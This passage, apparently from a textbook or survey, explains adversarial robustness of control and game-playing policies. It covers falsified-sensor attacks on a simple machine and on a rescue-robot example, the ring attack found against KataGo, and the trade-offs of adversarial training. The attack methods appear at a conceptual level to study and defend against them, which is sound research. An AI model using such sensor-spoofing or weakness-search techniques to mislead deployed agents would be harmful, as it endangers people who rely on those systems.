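If the error e grows by exactly 10 per cent per step, the bracket is zero and the readings follow the normal dynamics. The policy steers the reading to zero, so the machine's true position becomes −e. An error that starts at 0.01 reaches 1.2 after 50 steps and passes 10 after 73. Beyond a distance of 10, the machine cannot return if its control input is limited to 1. An ordinary fault is very unlikely to grow at this rate, but an attacker who knows the dynamics can arrange it.

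An independent sensor restores the missing evidence. If a second position sensor has random errors of 0.1, the two readings differ by more than three times that error after 36 steps, when the machine can still recover. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rescue robot whose cameras an attacker can falsify but whose internal accelerometers the attacker cannot reach. In the paper's simulated grid, an attacker led the agent to the wrong cell by shifting two landmarks. The walls stayed in place, so the agent could have noticed that the landmarks were at the wrong distance from them.

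The extra sensor has to measure something that matters to the task. In the later tests with a pole on a cart, a trustworthy reading of the pole helped more than a trustworthy reading of the cart. The policy also had to learn to use the trustworthy reading, which it did by training against an attacker.

### When worst cases are rare enough to ignore

People often reply that worst cases hardly ever happen, so designers should prepare for ordinary noise and wear. The history of the Go program KataGo partly supports this. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before they trained a program to search for weaknesses.

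The reply holds if nobody gains from causing a failure and the conditions that cause it are as rare in use as among all possible conditions. Suppose a failure occurs by chance in one episode in a million. A robot that runs 100 episodes a day would fail this way about once in 27 years. A fleet of 1,000 would fail this way about once every ten days, which is far too often if each failure could kill someone.

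An attacker can create the conditions for a failure deliberately, so the low chance of meeting them by accident no longer limits the harm. An attack that always works causes more failures than accidents do once it occurs in more than one episode in a million. The amount of computation needed to find a weakness then matters more than the weakness's rarity. Finding the ring attack against KataGo took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but finding the trick that ended games early took only 20. The search also has to succeed only once if people can copy the attack, and they could copy the ring attack without a computer.

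An operator can make an attacker's search harder by preventing outsiders from running copies of the policy. This helps less if the attacker can practise on a similar system. The adversary trained against KataGo won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without having trained against it. The human expert also beat Leela Zero.

### What adversarial training protects

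Adversarial training exposes a policy to an attacker while it is still learning. Its effect on the one-variable machine can be calculated exactly. The table compares the best response to independent sensor noise of size σ with the best response to errors that an attacker chooses, up to the same size:

| | Best against random errors | Best against chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| Control input u | −0.19 × reading | −1.1 × reading |
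| Jitter from random errors | 0.46σ | 1.1σ |
| Largest distance under chosen errors | 2.1σ | 1.1σ |
| Actuator strengths it can handle | 0.53 to 11 times normal | 0.09 to 1.9 times normal |
| One-step delay | keeps control | growing swings |

Preparing the policy for the attacker halves its worst error but more than doubles its jitter in normal operation. The prepared policy responds strongly, which also protects it when an actuator is weakened. But the strong response makes it do worse when an actuator is too strong, and makes it lose control when readings arrive one step late. Whether the protection extends to a new fault depends on whether that fault calls for a similar response.

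Experiments with neural networks also show limited protection. Franzmeyer and colleagues scored attacks by how much they reduced the agent's return, averaged over the tasks. Training against the older kind of sensor attacker lowered that attack's score from 87 to 79. The nearly consistent attack's score stayed almost the same, going from 67 to 65, and the perfect attack's score rose from 57 to 65. Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The defences helped more when the attacker could change the readings only slightly.

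Gu and colleagues tested the same training method, ATLA, on robot-arm tasks where the scene changed instead of the sensors. For example, a door's distance and the height of its handle varied together. ATLA was less robust than RSC, a method designed for such linked changes. The comparison didn't include an ordinary policy, so it doesn't show whether ATLA's training helped at all.

Training against an attacker seems more useful when the attacker acts through the same channel as the later change. In the earlier drone test, training against an opponent that pushed the drone reduced crashes, but varying the physics instead reduced them further and lowered accuracy less under normal conditions.

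The effort needed to protect an agent also depends on how many kinds of attack it must resist. KataGo needed ring positions in only 0.08 per cent of its training games to become resistant to the original attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, and the resulting version could still be beaten. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding many different attacks with less computing, or training against a varied population of opponents.

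They also suggest updating the program while it is under attack, since an adversary can practise against a frozen policy for as long as it likes. The program would then keep learning, and an attacker could try to corrupt what it learns.
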